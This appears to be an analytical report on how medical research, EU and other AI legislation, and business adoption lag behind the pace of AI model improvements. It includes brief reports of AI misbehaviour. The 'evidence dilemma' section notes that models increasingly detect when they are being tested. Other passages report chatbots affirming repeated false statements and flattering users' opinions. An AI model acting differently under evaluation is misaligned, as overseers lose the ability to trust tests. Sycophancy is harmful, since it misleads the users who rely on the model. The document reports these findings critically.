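The most rigorous medical studies have some of the longest lags. Randomised trials assign people by chance to use a tool or do without it, which makes it easier to tell whether the tool caused any difference in results. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found only 84 such trials, 0.7% of their records. Where they could measure a lag, the median trial tested a model 21 months old, while the median preprint tested one three months old.

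Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials are late mainly because of the models researchers choose, rather than the time trials take. Trials need approval, participants and a follow-up period, and typically take one to two years to get from design to publication. But the study found that 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued, compared with 16% of the preprints. The other 22 trials tested families still in development, and their lag differed from that of other studies by only 0.02 quarters, or about two days.

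It would be encouraging if the lag came from the choice of older models rather than from slow research, since choosing a newer model is easier than running a faster trial. But the evidence for this is weak, because a model that is current when a trial begins may be discontinued by the time the results are published. Researchers who chose GPT-3.5 in early 2023 and published in 2025 would be counted as having tested a discontinued family, even though their choice was reasonable at the time. Looking only at families still in development therefore leaves out the trials that slowness harmed most.

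The lag for current families is also a poor measure of how long a trial took. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, yet its median lag over more than three years was one quarter, which is possible only if the calculation usually assumes that researchers used a recent version. A trial published in late 2024 that used the original GPT-4 would therefore look up to date. Readers often can't check which version was used, because half of the trials didn't report it. The sample is also small, at 22 trials, and the confidence interval extends half a quarter in either direction.

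There is better evidence that much of the delay comes before peer review. In April 2026, PLOS One published a comparison of doctoral students with "generative AI" on life science exam questions. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) points out that the AI was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. The journal received the paper in December 2025, when the model was 19 months old, and review and production added only four months. Turner thinks the researchers probably did much of the work in 2024 and 2025, so even an instant decision would have left readers with an old result.

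Researchers may also choose an older model deliberately. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) that closed models, which outsiders can use but not inspect, are mostly unsuited to science, and that researchers should justify the model they pick. A company can change or withdraw a closed model, after which nobody can repeat the experiment. Someone who wants to understand how language models process grammar may learn more from an open model two years behind the frontier than from the newest product. These reasons are a much weaker defence for using an old model in a study meant to help hospitals decide what to buy.

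Researchers could also plan a trial to allow replacing the model partway through, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest. This reduces the lag but makes the result harder to interpret. If doctors used one model for half the patients and its successor for the rest, the trial measures the average effect of two tools, and it may have too few patients to estimate either one's effect precisely. That may be acceptable for testing whether doctors benefit from an AI assistant that is kept up to date, but not if a regulator has to approve a particular model.

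Careful research could trail the models by less than it does now. But a trial designed around the best model available at the time would still usually be a year or two behind by publication, or three to six doublings at the four-month rate.

### From one model to "AI"

Old results can mislead readers who don't know which model produced them. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, rather than about the models tested. The odds of this rose by about 23% with each year of publication. If GPT-4o mini got 60% of the diagnoses right in a 2024 study, that finding stays true, but the claim that "AI gets 60% of diagnoses right" may be false before the paper is published.

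A University of Oxford trial of health advice shows how a result changes on its way to the public. The researchers gave people medical scenarios and had them consult GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, while a control group used no language model. Reiter (2026) reports in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting* that people identified at least one relevant condition 42–54% of the time with GPT-4o, 39–50% with Llama 3 and 34–40% with Command R+.

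One health trial measured how well people did with a model's help, but Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* summarized it as finding that "AI often gave wrong health advice", mostly because of how users asked their questions. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose objected that the study covered only three models, all by then old or little used.

Roose was right about the percentages. When Reiter wrote about the trial in March 2026, GPT-4o was 22 months old and OpenAI had released GPT-5.4. Between those two models, time horizons on METR's software tasks had grown from minutes to hours. That growth doesn't measure how much medical advice improved, but it makes it very unlikely that the trial's success rates still apply. The trial's ranking of models is also out of date. As Reiter says, GPT-4o's lead over Command R+ does not mean that GPT-5.4 will beat Cohere's newer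 Command A.

The trial's evidence about people is still useful. Users did poorly with all three models, in large part because of how they asked for help. A hospital that reads about a new model's excellent exam score should still ask how the model performs when a worried person describes the symptoms badly. A better model might ask for the missing details, so the size of the problem may well have changed, but nobody can infer that from the release date. Roose is right that the trial doesn't measure how current models perform, but showing that they do better would take another trial.

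Other headlines generalise from the weakest model in a study. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform* covers a University of Arizona experiment in which researchers repeated 100 false statements to seven models up to 50 times each. GPT-3.5 affirmed false statements in 12.3% of interactions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in less than 1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%. DeepSeek-R1 resisted repetition but gave in to 22.2% of the more argumentative prompts, although some of its sarcastic answers were hard to classify. A warning about DeepSeek-R1 would have been fair, but most of the models held up well, and none were new when the article appeared in 2026.

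Repeating a study on a newer model doesn't always change the conclusion. Researchers at Washington State University and elsewhere asked ChatGPT whether 719 hypotheses from business journals were true. SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT Was Asked the Same Question 10 Times. The Answers Kept Changing* reports that GPT-3.5 was right 76.5% of the time in 2024 and the free GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time in 2025. The lead author drew conclusions about what "current AI tools" can understand, which a test of a free model can't support. But for the many people who use the free version, this test was more relevant than one of the best model on the market.

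### Which findings last

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, investigated how many of 50 widely cited findings about language models still hold. They repeated the original tests on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend to each effect and compared its size in September 2026 with the original. They called a finding expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect was left.

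| Result by September 2026 | Number of findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | miscounting letters; missing facts in the middle of long texts; inventing citations |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | social biases; judges' preference for long answers; vulnerability to hidden instructions |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | mostly preferences and judgment |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | models preferring their own writing; praise that follows the user's opinion; poor random numbers |

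Most of the findings had disappeared or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. A tendency to overcomplicate simple mathematics disappeared fastest, after about six weeks, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a summary of a report in Nature. By contrast, models continued to describe Black women as resilient disproportionately often for more than three years.

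The mean evaluation lag in medicine is 18 months. If this figure and Queen and Zou's applied to the same kind of claim, a typical paper about a model's failings would describe a problem that newer models had largely overcome. The figures don't match exactly, because Queen and Zou start counting at publication, when the tested model was already some months old, and medical papers cover much besides failings. Still, the comparison suggests that readers should check any claim that AI can't do something before repeating it.

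Widely cited findings may fade faster than ordinary ones. A company embarrassed by a famous failure can train its next model to avoid it. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that AI companies spend their time on models that "respond to observed problems". Striking results are also more likely to attract citations, and some may be striking partly by luck, in which case repeating the study would have shown a smaller effect even on the same model. Queen and Zou posted their work online without peer review. Their trends also combine small and large models, so an effect that has expired in the overall trend may still appear in some models.

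The pattern in the table still makes sense. Newer models have mostly overcome errors on tasks with a clear right answer, because developers can measure those errors and train them away. Flattery is harder to remove that way because users may like it.

Safety results need the same caution as capability results. *The Moving Target* compares three successive generations of four open model lines, including Qwen and Mistral, on five trustworthiness benchmarks. Scores changed between generations by much more than chance would explain. The paper measures how much scores changed, not whether they rose or fell, so a good score for one version is a poor guarantee that the next will also score well.

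The harm from a model's fault can keep growing even after newer models have mostly fixed it. In one 2023 study, 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented any. Yet when Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues searched 2.47 million biomedical papers, they found that fake references had risen from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, according to The Decoder (*AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*).

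Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a similar rise but a far higher total. Yin estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone, while Topaz's team found 4,046 over about three years. Yin also searched preprint servers, where papers can appear without peer review. Topaz's team counted a reference as fabricated only if its title was missing from four large databases.

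The harm from invented references depends on how many people use the models as well as how often the models fail. If a model invents references a tenth as often but people use it for a hundred times as many papers, ten times as many fake references will appear. Some authors also use older models, and biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication, so those published in early 2026 reflect the models of 2025 or earlier. Invented references may become rarer in print as better models spread, but it would be a mistake for journal editors to stop checking for them because the newest models are reliable.

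Success rates, rankings and claims that AI can't do something depend almost entirely on the model tested. Iacono expects findings about trust, learning and working habits to last longer, though he warns that they too depend partly on what the model can do. An explanation of why models make a certain error can stay true after the error rate changes, as long as the cause remains. For example, models from 2026 still show the reversal curse, though less strongly than earlier models did. This is the failure to work out that B is A after learning that A is B.

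Findings about past events don't become outdated when new models are released. A court deciding whether a chatbot harmed someone in 2024 needs evidence about the model that person used, not a test of the newest one.

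## How long laws and public bodies take

The European Union's AI Act is the best case for measuring how far law lags behind AI, because officials published a dated document at almost every stage. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications, and requires companies to disclose chatbots and deepfakes. During the negotiations, legislators added rules for general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT.

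### The AI Act, stage by stage

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published an AI strategy in April 2018. According to the slide deck *A European approach to Artificial Intelligence*, an expert group developed guidelines in 2018 and 2019, and the Commission held a public consultation after its White Paper of February 2020. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 (Library of Congress, *European Union*, 2021). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, reached a political agreement on it in December 2023 (Madiega, *Artificial intelligence act*, 2024).

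The table counts months from the proposal. The last column gives METR's 50% time horizon for a well-known model of the time.

| Stage | Event | Months from proposal | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | AI strategy, April 2018 | −36 | – |
| Gathering evidence | White Paper, February 2020 | −14 | – |
| Drafting | Proposal, April 2021 | 0 | – |
| Technical standards | Commission's request, May 2023; still late in July 2026 | 25 onwards | – |
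| Adoption | Political agreement, December 2023 | 32 | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) |
| Adoption | Entry into force, August 2024 | 39 | about 5 minutes (GPT-4o) |
| Application | First bans, February 2025 | 45 | 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Application | Duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | 51 | 3.6 hours (GPT-5) |
| Enforcement | Power to fine the makers of those models, August 2026 | 63 | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
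| Application | High-risk uses, December 2027 | 79 | – |
| Application | High-risk products, August 2028 | 87 | – |

Much of the delay comes after a law has passed. The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), originally gave companies 24 months to prepare for most of its duties for high-risk systems. They now have 40 months, slightly longer than the 39 months the Act took to go from proposal to entry into force.

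Some systems will remain exempt from the EU AI Act for even longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they haven't changed, more than nine years after the Act was proposed. A private company could in principle run an unchanged system indefinitely without complying. Fast progress may limit this exemption, because a company that rebuilds its product around a new model risks losing it.

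The growth in time horizons matters more for some of these rules than for others. If a bank uses a biased score to refuse someone a loan, the applicant suffers the same wrong whether the software dates from 2021 or 2027, so duties that depend on how AI is used go out of date slowly. The duties the EU wrote last depend on what a model can do, and they go out of date much faster.

### The late addition of general-purpose models

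Governments noticed general-purpose AI soon after the 2021 proposal, which Emborg, writing in Verfassungsblog, blamed for failing to anticipate large language models. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Slovenia held the Council's rotating presidency and circulated a compromise text that defined the category. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces part of it. According to the text, a system for tasks such as translation or answering questions has no "intended purpose" in the Act's sense, so the Act would not cover it unless someone combined it with a high-risk application.

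The Council reversed that decision to leave these systems out. Its position of 6 December 2022 applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that become part of high-risk ones. The press release *Council of EU* (2022) adds that a later act would settle the details, after a consultation and an impact assessment. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, so the Council's negotiators must have done most of this work before the release.

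Parliament went further in June 2023, when it voted 499 to 28 for a position that placed duties directly on the providers of such models. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) describes these as duties to protect health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with extra transparency for systems like ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Council presidency's approach days before what might have been the final negotiating session, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

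The duties applied from August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. If the Commission had begun with a new proposal in June 2023 and needed the same 51 months, the duties would have started in September 2027. A separate, narrower law might have passed faster, but the comparison suggests that having a draft already under negotiation, even an imperfect one, saved time when the technology changed.

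### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to change the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. The amendment took the same institutions eight months, compared with 39 for the original Act.

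The text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex officially attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up national authorities. It adds that keeping the old date risked a significant increase in costs. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write the harmonised standards by April 2025. These standards turn a general duty, such as managing risk, into technical steps that a company can follow and an inspector can check. The IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich considered the August 2026 date practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*.

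Late standards explain only part of the decision. The Commission had proposed that the duties for listed uses begin six months after it confirmed that standards or other tools were available, and by December 2027 at the latest. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says that the Council and Parliament both rejected this mechanism in favour of fixed dates. They chose the latest dates in the Commission's plan, so the duties can't start sooner even if the standards are ready early.

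Fixed dates have the advantage that companies can plan for them and the Commission can't extend them by finishing its own work late. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for Parliament, reports that the technology trade association CCIA Europe had asked for exactly these two deadlines, while the consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay. She also describes the proposal as part of a wider campaign to make European companies more competitive by reducing regulation. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

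Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules". TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes her and cites media reports that American and European technology firms had lobbied Brussels to ease the rules, though this doesn't establish that the lobbying worked. Even if the missing standards made some delay hard to avoid, politicians decided its length and could have given the standards bodies and national authorities more money or earlier deadlines.

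Public bodies have continued to run late. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. Legal 500 reports that the final version was still unpublished on 20 November. A company can't prepare efficiently for duties in 2027 if it doesn't know whether they apply to its product.

### How a compute threshold ages

The Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". To identify these models quickly, legislators set a threshold for the computation used in training. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that total, but ten thousand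 such chips, all sustaining that speed, would take less than 12 days.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the total includes the main training run, fine-tuning (further training on selected material), and the computation that developers use to generate artificial training data. It leaves out inference, the computation that a finished model uses to answer its users.

Regulators had good reasons to choose training compute as a measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that a model's accuracy in training improves predictably with compute, and that outsiders can detect and count compute, partly because so few companies make the chips. Developers can also estimate training compute before training begins, whereas test results come later and may be wrong because benchmarks are unreliable.

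The link between the number and what a model can do weakens as methods improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. Suppose that the computation needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months. A model that needed 10^25 operations in December 2023, when legislators agreed on the Act, would need only

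10^25 / 2^6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^23

four years later. It would be just as capable, but its training would fall 64 times below the threshold.

Extra computation at the time of use weakens the link further. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem on 10% of its attempts, and a computer can recognise a correct answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

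A model may become more capable by using more compute at inference, but its legal status under a training-compute threshold stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model reasons at length or makes repeated attempts. That hundredfold difference is an illustration, not a measurement of a particular model. The paper also compares existing training-compute thresholds and finds that none of them imposes a duty based on inference.

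This loophole has limits, because whoever uses a model this way pays for the additional computation every time, and repeated attempts help much less when nobody can tell which answer is right. Developers have cheaper ways to stay under the threshold. One is fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Another is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the answers of a large one and keeps much of its ability.

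Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, but it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. The threshold could be meant to catch models with dangerous abilities or only the most advanced models, and a single number can't do both for long. It should fall as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to catch dangerous abilities, but should probably rise if the aim is to catch only the most advanced models, because leading developers keep using more computation.

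The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This makes the outdated number less harmful, provided that someone tests the smaller models and identifies those that qualify. The threshold saves regulators from testing every model, but as it becomes outdated, they need those tests again.

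### Other governments

The EU's pace is not typical. The next table gives the number of months from formal proposal until a duty became binding, and until an authority could first penalize a breach. An actual penalty may come much later.

| Measure | Proposal | Binding from | Months to legal force | Months to first possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, first bans | April 2021 | February 2025 | 45 | 51 |
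| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | 63 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 | 79 |
| EU Omnibus, ban on "nudification" | November 2025 | December 2026 | 12 | 12 |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 12 |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 22 |
| China, human-like AI services | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 | 7 |
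| White House accord | – | never (voluntary) | – | – |
| United Kingdom | no bill | – | – | – |

California was fast partly because SB 53 requires less than the EU's rules for high-risk AI. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Developers can comply without waiting for a technical standard. The EU's rules cover products from CV-sorting software to medical devices, and inspectors need detailed criteria to judge these products.

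The choice of starting date also makes California look faster. Its legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. California took 23 months from the introduction of that bill in February 2024 to get a frontier AI law into force. Ogburn's estimate for accident compensation depended on the starting date in the same way.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but takes effect longer after being signed. In Illinois, audits start in 2028 under SB 315. Audits need qualified auditors and agreed methods, so a later start is easier to justify for them than for a requirement to publish a document.

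China's rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, became binding within seven months of the first public draft. A Chinese agency can issue such rules without taking a bill through a legislature. The Omnibus ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took about a year, even though Niestadt's summary of the Commission's main proposals does not include it. Europe can move nearly as fast as California when legislators want a narrow rule and already have a law to attach it to.

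The White House accord of September 2026 avoided the wait for legislation, but it is voluntary, so no regulator can punish a company for breaking it. The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but more than two years later it had not introduced a frontier AI bill. Because that delay is still continuing, an average that included only finished laws would omit it and make governments look faster than they are.

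### The evidence dilemma

From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a legislature is being slow or cautious. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. If policymakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work. If they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. This is similar to Collingridge's dilemma, but concerns evidence about risks rather than foresight.

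The report itself shows how quickly evidence ages. It said in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, had an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes, meaning an estimated 80% success rate on tasks that take a person that long. If "reliably" means 80% of the time, the report's figure was already too low by about a factor of two when it was published.

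One argument for acting early is that the delays add up. A study of harm might appear 18 months after the model it tested. If a legislature then takes 12 months, as California's did, the law arrives 30 months after the model, or seven and a half doublings at the four-month rate. Waiting for evidence also works badly for rare disasters. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. An attack would settle the question, but only after people had been harmed. Models are also increasingly able to detect when someone is testing them, so conclusive evidence may not exist before a release, however long a government waits.

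The best argument for waiting is that early rules often target the wrong things. The AI Act's 2021 draft left out the systems that soon mattered most. From February 2025, the Act required companies that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Niestadt reports that the Commission estimated that removing this duty would save businesses €222.75 million a year, more than half the savings it expected from its changes to the Act. Legislators softened the duty in July 2026 and no longer require any particular level of knowledge, but companies had already spent money complying with the original version.

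A simple inequality separates the points in dispute. Let H be the yearly cost of the harm if the risk is real, p the probability that it is real, e the share of the harm that the rule would prevent, and C the yearly cost of the rule. Ignoring other effects, the rule is worth having now if

p × e × H > C.

Suppose that the probability of harm is 5%, and that a rule would prevent 40% of the harm and cost €400 million a year. The harm must exceed €20 billion a year to justify the rule. If better evidence would allow legislators to write a rule twice as effective, that threshold falls to €10 billion. People can agree on the probability of harm and still disagree about the rule, because those who want to wait mostly worry that it would be ineffective, while those who want to act worry that the harm would be large.

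Rules that produce information at low cost, such as a duty to report serious incidents, do well on this test, and the reports help legislators estimate the other quantities. An expensive duty to design products in a particular way needs much better evidence. The inequality leaves out entrenchment, which would make an early mistake cost more than C because the bad rule would survive after everyone knew it was bad. The Omnibus is some evidence against that fear, since the EU loosened several rules and added a ban within eight months. But the same speed should concern supporters of early action, because a legislature could also use it to weaken a useful rule.

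### Is law always late?

Laws written for AI usually come late, but much of the law that applies to AI is older than the technology. Even without an AI act, someone who uses a cloned voice to steal money commits fraud, and a company that makes false claims about its chatbot can break consumer law.

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after the product appeared. The authority acted under the EU's general data protection law, which had applied since 2018, and OpenAI made changes before restoring the service in Italy about a month later. When the service returned, the European Parliament had not yet agreed its position on general-purpose models for the AI Act.

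General law can apply to AI immediately, but people may still wait a long time for a remedy. In November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discounted bereavement fare after his trip. Fifteen months later, in February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him under the existing law of negligent misrepresentation.

A more serious weakness of existing law is that violations can be hard to prove. The European Commission's *AI Act* page argues that existing law offers some protection but is insufficient, because people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision. An employer that rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin breaks discrimination law whether or not it uses software, but an applicant who never sees how the software ranked her may be unable to prove it. The AI Act's documentation duties would help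 by creating records before anyone complains, so postponing them can leave applicants with less evidence.

Some AI laws come before the harm they are meant to prevent. California's SB 53 concerns catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it passed before anyone had attributed such an event to a frontier model.

The EU's ban on nudification systems came after the harm. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, cites the widespread use of these systems as a reason for the ban. Many countries could already prosecute a person who shared images made with these systems. The new rule also covers companies that supply a system, if they intend it to make such images, or if such images are a foreseeable result and they have no adequate safeguards. Older law mostly lets victims act against the person who harmed them, but victims of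 this kind of abuse may never learn who that was.

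## How quickly AI is adopted and when its effects show

A more capable AI model affects the economy only when people put it to work, which they do in steps. Suppose a model becomes able to check invoices against contracts. A software company builds a product around it, and an accountant at a furniture maker tries the product and begins to use it every week. Later the furniture maker changes its procedures so that staff look only at the invoices the software flags. The same staff then handle more invoices, and government statisticians later record slightly higher output per hour.

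| Step | What delays it | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| A product | The model works in a demonstration but fails too often to sell | Product tests |
| A first trial | Contracts, security checks, lack of interest | Number of users |
| Regular use | People have to learn what the tool is good for | Hours of use |
| Reorganised work | Managers have to change jobs, procedures and who answers for mistakes | Surveys of firms |
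| More output | Stages that AI doesn't speed up hold back the rest | Finished products, sales |
| A change in statistics | The affected firms are a small part of the economy, and data arrive late | Productivity and employment |

Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, slides summarising an essay he wrote with Kapoor, has a shorter version of this chain. To illustrate the gap between a model and a product, he notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

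Narayanan also argues that slow adoption holds back capability. He says AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers needed cars on the road to collect the data to improve them. His argument applies best to work where feedback comes only from real use. Models have since improved greatly at programming and mathematics by training on problems whose answers a computer can check, which requires no customers.

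### What adoption figures count

Estimates of how many firms and people use AI vary enormously.

| What is counted | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| People who use ChatGPT in a week (OpenAI) | more than 800 million | October 2025 |
| US firms that use AI (Census Bureau) | about 18%, then 22% | November 2025, July 2026 |
| Firms that use AI in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | 69% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
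| Organisations that use AI in at least one function (McKinsey) | 88% | 2025 |
| Firms with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling up agents (McKinsey) | 27%, then 40% | 2025, 2026 |
| Share of US work hours in which people use generative AI | 0.5–3.5% | August 2024 |

The 69% figure comes from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report in *Firm Data on AI*. They note that recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten, and attribute this to when the surveys were run, how the questions were worded, and who answered.

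Estimates of AI adoption depend on how surveys count firms. If a survey gives every firm equal weight, a two-person bakery counts as much as a bank. Larger firms use AI more, so the estimate rises when researchers weight firms by their number of employees. In February 2024, the Census survey found that 5% of American firms used AI, or 9% when weighted in this way. McKinsey's figure of 88% includes even organisations where only one department uses AI.

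The wording of a survey question can matter as much. The manager of a small firm may say that it doesn't use AI, but if the question mentions writing text, she may remember that she writes advertisements with ChatGPT. In paid online surveys, people may also pretend to be executives to collect the money. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of respondents were impostors. They avoided this problem by using central banks' existing panels, whose members are unpaid.

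None of these surveys shows how much work people do with AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but at most 3.5% of work hours involved it. Narayanan puts the corresponding gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range are a quarter of the share of hours, so the calculation assumes that people get 25% more done in the hours when they use AI.

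A count of users can also leave unclear which model they use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that almost a year after "thinking" models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. These models reason at length before answering and were the most capable available. Their use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose between models automatically. Much of the delay seems to have come from a menu that few people opened, so a change to the product could remove it almost at once, which isn't possible when a firm has to redesign its accounts department.

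The two authors also criticise a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, because two months is too short for people to change how they work. They say growth then slowed, to about 200 million users a year later. Growth later picked up again. OpenAI reported 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 800 million 14 months later, a doubling every seven months. The number of people who try AI has therefore grown at close to the rate in the slow estimate for time horizons.

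Adoption by firms has been much slower. The share of firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose by four percentage points in eight months. The number of firms using AI grew by about a fifth in that time, while a time horizon that doubles every four months would have grown fourfold. If the share keeps rising by half a point a month, half of American firms will use AI by early 2031. This projection is rough because adoption often speeds up before it levels off. Firms do seem to predict their own AI use fairly well. In December 2025, their answers implied that 21% would use AI six months later, which was close to the actual share.

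### How gains shrink on the way to the customer

Programmers adopted AI early and keep detailed records of their work, so researchers can follow the gains from one stage to the next. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three trials with 4,867 developers, in which companies gave a randomly chosen group an assistant that suggested the next lines of code. That group completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

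More recent tools write whole programs. To get as much as possible out of them, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software firm told its engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the firm's developers and found that monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

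It took ten months to get there, even though the firm did not limit its engineers' spending on AI tools. The announcement itself changed little. Developers produced about 12% more when they started using AI and kept improving as they used it more. He and colleagues regard the firm as an unusually favourable case, so its result is closer to an upper bound than an average.

AI probably caused only part of the doubling. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was a 46% increase. Two other methods gave increases of roughly 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. Those two estimates are probably too low, because the methods attribute most of the firm-wide rise in early 2026 to the passage of time rather than to AI, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

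Reviewing became the bottleneck. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. People reviewed 89% of the changes before the mandate and 68% by the end, while AI tools went from reviewing 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality but little evidence against slower damage, such as code that nobody on the staff understands.

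The gain was also expensive and uneven. Monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Developers who adopted AI produced 44% more in parts of the codebase that the firm had started since 2022, and 12% more in older parts, where the effect was not statistically significant. A bank that runs on decades-old software might therefore gain much less than this firm did.

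A pull request is still some way from a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several stages of software development for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The figures below are for developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

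| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 180% increase in coding activity led to a 30% increase in releases. In four large app marketplaces, developers published more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. MIT Sloan reports that downloads and user reviews also did not keep up with the number of releases. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. They also have no data on software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

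They explain the shrinkage by the difficulty of replacing human work at later stages with more code. Economists measure this with an elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily take the place of another. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low. To see what that implies, let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, both equal to 1 at the start. If the two have equal weight, then with an elasticity of 0.25, output is

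Y = (0.5 × X^(−3) + 0.5 × H^(−3))^(−1/3).

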